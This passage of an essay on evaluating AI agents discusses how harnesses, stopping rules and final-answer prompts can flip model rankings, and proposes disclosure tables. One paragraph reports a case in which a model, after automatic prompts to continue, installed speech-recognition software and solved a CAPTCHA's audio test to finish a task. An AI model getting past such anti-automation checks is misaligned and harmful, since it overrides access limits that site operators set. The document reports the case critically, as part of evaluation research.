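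Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model. They tested three closely matched models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, twice each. The order of two models flipped in six of the nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those flips depend on a lead of half a point, which is one outcome out of 200.

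Liu and Han's best-measured exception involves a rule for ending a run. On 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When a reply reaches its length limit, OpenCode does not ask the model to continue, whereas Claude Code did. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks in OpenCode with a higher limit, successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase just short of statistical significance.

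These harness studies show that a ranking can depend on the harness and that the way a run ends sometimes contributes. None of them isolates the effect of the last prompt, so measuring how much of a reversal a summary prompt would cause requires a paired replay.

### Three meanings of fairness

In the invented case, the evaluator treated A and B alike in both tables, so requiring equal treatment doesn't settle which table to use. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) points out that when a run is stopped also determines what claims its score can support. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the comparison is for. Fairness could mean using the same procedure for every model, giving each model an equal opportunity to show what it found, or producing scores that match each model's performance as deployed.

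The best argument for an identical procedure is that outsiders can check it. Every model gets the same limits, prompt and settings, so the evaluator has little room to favour one. This matters because the company that makes B would have an obvious reason to publish the second table and leave out the first. The main objection is that an identical procedure can suit one model better than another. The PaperBench prompts apparently suited o1, and the rule in OpenHands against repeated actions mostly stopped Kimi. Someone also has to choose the procedure, and treating models equally is no reason to prefer a rule that scores missing answers as zero over one that asks for them.

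Equal opportunity means every model gets a workable chance to state what it has found. If one provider's system returns an empty reply after a long search, the evaluator might change a setting or retry to get an answer. The Harrow Point run supports doing this, because it scored zero even though its search succeeded.

But the extra calls go mainly to models that do not finish. B gets 300 and A only 50. A gets no chance to revise its 350 wrong answers, although it might have corrected some if it had kept searching until its limit. The evaluator must also judge what counts as a workable chance, which leaves room for favouritism. One partial remedy is to credit recovered answers only when the transcript supports them, so that a model isn't rewarded for guessing after a fruitless search. Another is to make the extra call on every run, but that can turn right answers into wrong ones.

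Users care how an agent performs as deployed. If a product shows only a notice that the agent has stopped after 100 steps, B's success rate in that product is 55%. If the product always prompts the agent for a final answer, the rate is 66.2%. For this reason, Vats and Golev compare pairs of harness and model.

However, such a score describes the product and may not last, since a developer could add a final-answer turn in an afternoon and move B from second place to first. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues accept that users get the model and harness together. But they argue that a comparison between models still has to separate out the model's contribution, because that is what readers of a model ranking want to know. This seems right, so performance as deployed is a poor basis for claims about models in general.

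### Choosing a rule for the purpose

The operators of a public leaderboard need to use the same procedure for every model, because they have to compare entries from competing companies and defend the result. They should show each model's score before and after the final-answer turn, and choose the main column before they see any scores. The score after the turn is a reasonable choice for open search questions, and the score before it is safer for multiple-choice questions, where models can gain points by guessing. If the two columns rank the models differently, the operators should note this next to the ranking.

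Zhang and colleagues' paper on disclosure offers two valid designs for comparing models. One uses a single published harness for every model. The other varies both the models and the harnesses, with at least two of each. The second design takes little extra work if the harnesses differ only in whether they end with a final-answer turn. The evaluator then needs one set of saved transcripts from each of two models, scored with and without that turn.

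*Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) measures how much the gap between two models changes when a language-model judge assesses the same runs under two different instructions. One instruction is to predict whether the agent succeeded, and the other is to confirm success only if the record supports it. The researchers subtract one model's lead under the second instruction from its lead under the first. The same calculation applies to the final-answer turn. In the invented case, A's lead goes from 5.0 points to −4.3, so the turn shifts the comparison by 9.3 points. A joint bootstrap over the questions gives an interval for this figure.

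A company choosing a product should test it as deployed, including what it does when it reaches its limit. If the company is building its own agent with B, it also has to decide whether to add the turn. For every 1,000 questions, the turn would give users 112 more right answers and 167 more wrong ones where they would otherwise have received nothing. That is acceptable for suggesting places to eat but not for checking drug interactions. Cost may matter more than either ranking. Vats and Golev found that one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, though their success rates differed by at most 8 points.

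The company should also review what agents do after an extra prompt. Li and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the test. Two ended the run there, and the model scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted the model twice to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and received full marks. Unlike a final-answer turn, these prompts left the agent its tools, but the case shows that a higher score can come from behaviour the company does not want.

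Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack. Missing a real ability is usually the worse error, because the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs, while a score that is too high usually leads to unnecessary precautions or a delay. And someone who wanted to misuse the model would ask again if it didn't state its answer.

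These tests should therefore give each model a generous chance to show what it can do, even if runs then end differently for different models. Starace and colleagues present PaperBench as a possible measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and do not regard their scores as an upper limit on what the models can do. A safety evaluator using their results should take the higher figure for each model, 21.0% for Claude and 24.4% for o1, instead of choosing one setup for both. When o1 had 36 hours instead of 12, it reached 26.0%.

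This approach has risks. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the evaluator should repeat the best setup on fresh runs. On a multiple-choice test, forced guesses can push a model over a threshold without showing any ability. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they tested, which matters because a safety threshold depends on the score. A tool-free last call is often not enough, since a model that runs out of turns halfway through a simulated attack needs more turns with its tools.

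### What to fix in advance and publish

Whatever the purpose, the evaluator should fix the rule before the first scored run. *AGIBenchmark* did this for agents that reply in plain text instead of submitting their work. It ends the run without sending a reminder, records it as incomplete under a separate label, and reports how often this happens for each model. Plans sometimes have to change, and *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* is a good example of how to handle this. Its researchers wrote down their predictions before the main runs, fixed each amendment before the runs it applied to, and listed every departure from the plan. They did not deposit the document with an outside registry, which would have let others check the dates.

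In their disclosure paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for publication, with seven parts covering execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. Several of its fields apply to a final-answer turn, including the stopping rule, the retry policy, the way the harness shortens its history and the output parser. But it has no specific field for the text of a summary prompt or the number of runs that needed one, and without those a reader could not explain why A and B changed places.

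A record for the final-answer turn can fill that gap. For the invented case, the settings might look like this:

| Item | Setting for both models |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The run has ended without a readable answer. A natural reply of "not determined" counts as an answer. |
| Prompt text | The neutral prompt from the Harrow Point example, printed in full, with each task's own question inserted |
| Tool setting | Tool choice set to "none", with the tool definitions left in the request |
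| History shown | All of it. If it is too long, the harness removes the oldest tool results first and keeps the model's own messages. |
| Answering model | The model under test, with its usual settings and up to 8,000 tokens for the reply |
| Retries | One after an empty reply, an attempted tool call or a loop, and none after an abstention |
| Extractor and grader | A program takes the text after the last "Final answer:", and a language-model judge compares it with the reference answer. A person checks 50 replies per model. |
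| Main score | The score after the turn, with no penalty for wrong answers |

The results need a separate column for each model. Because the counts below are whole runs, A's recovery rate is 94% instead of 93%.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right before the turn | 600 | 550 |
| Wrong before the turn | 350 | 150 |
| No readable answer | 50 (5%) | 300 (30%) |
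| Runs with a shortened history in the turn | 6 | 41 |
| Answers recovered | 47 (94%) | 279 (93%) |
| Recovered answers that were right | 19 (40%) | 112 (40%) |
| Abstained when asked | 2 | 13 |
| No readable reply when asked | 1 | 8 |
| Score before the turn | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Score after the turn | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Gain in points, with 95% interval | 1.9 (1.1 to 2.7) | 11.2 (9.2 to 13.2) |

The table shows that B moved ahead because it had six times as many unanswered runs, since the two models' recovery rates and accuracy on recovered answers are almost the same. If B's recovery rate had been 93% and A's only 60%, the first thing to check would be a technical fault, such as empty replies from A's provider.

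The evaluator should also publish the transcripts if the benchmark's rules allow it, with the final-answer replies in separate files. Other researchers could then test a different prompt on the same runs. If a paper has room for only two numbers per model, the most useful are the score before the final-answer turn and the no-answer rate. Readers can calculate from them that asking for a final answer only in runs that lack one could put A anywhere from 60% to 65% and B anywhere from 55% to 85%, so the order of the two models is not settled.
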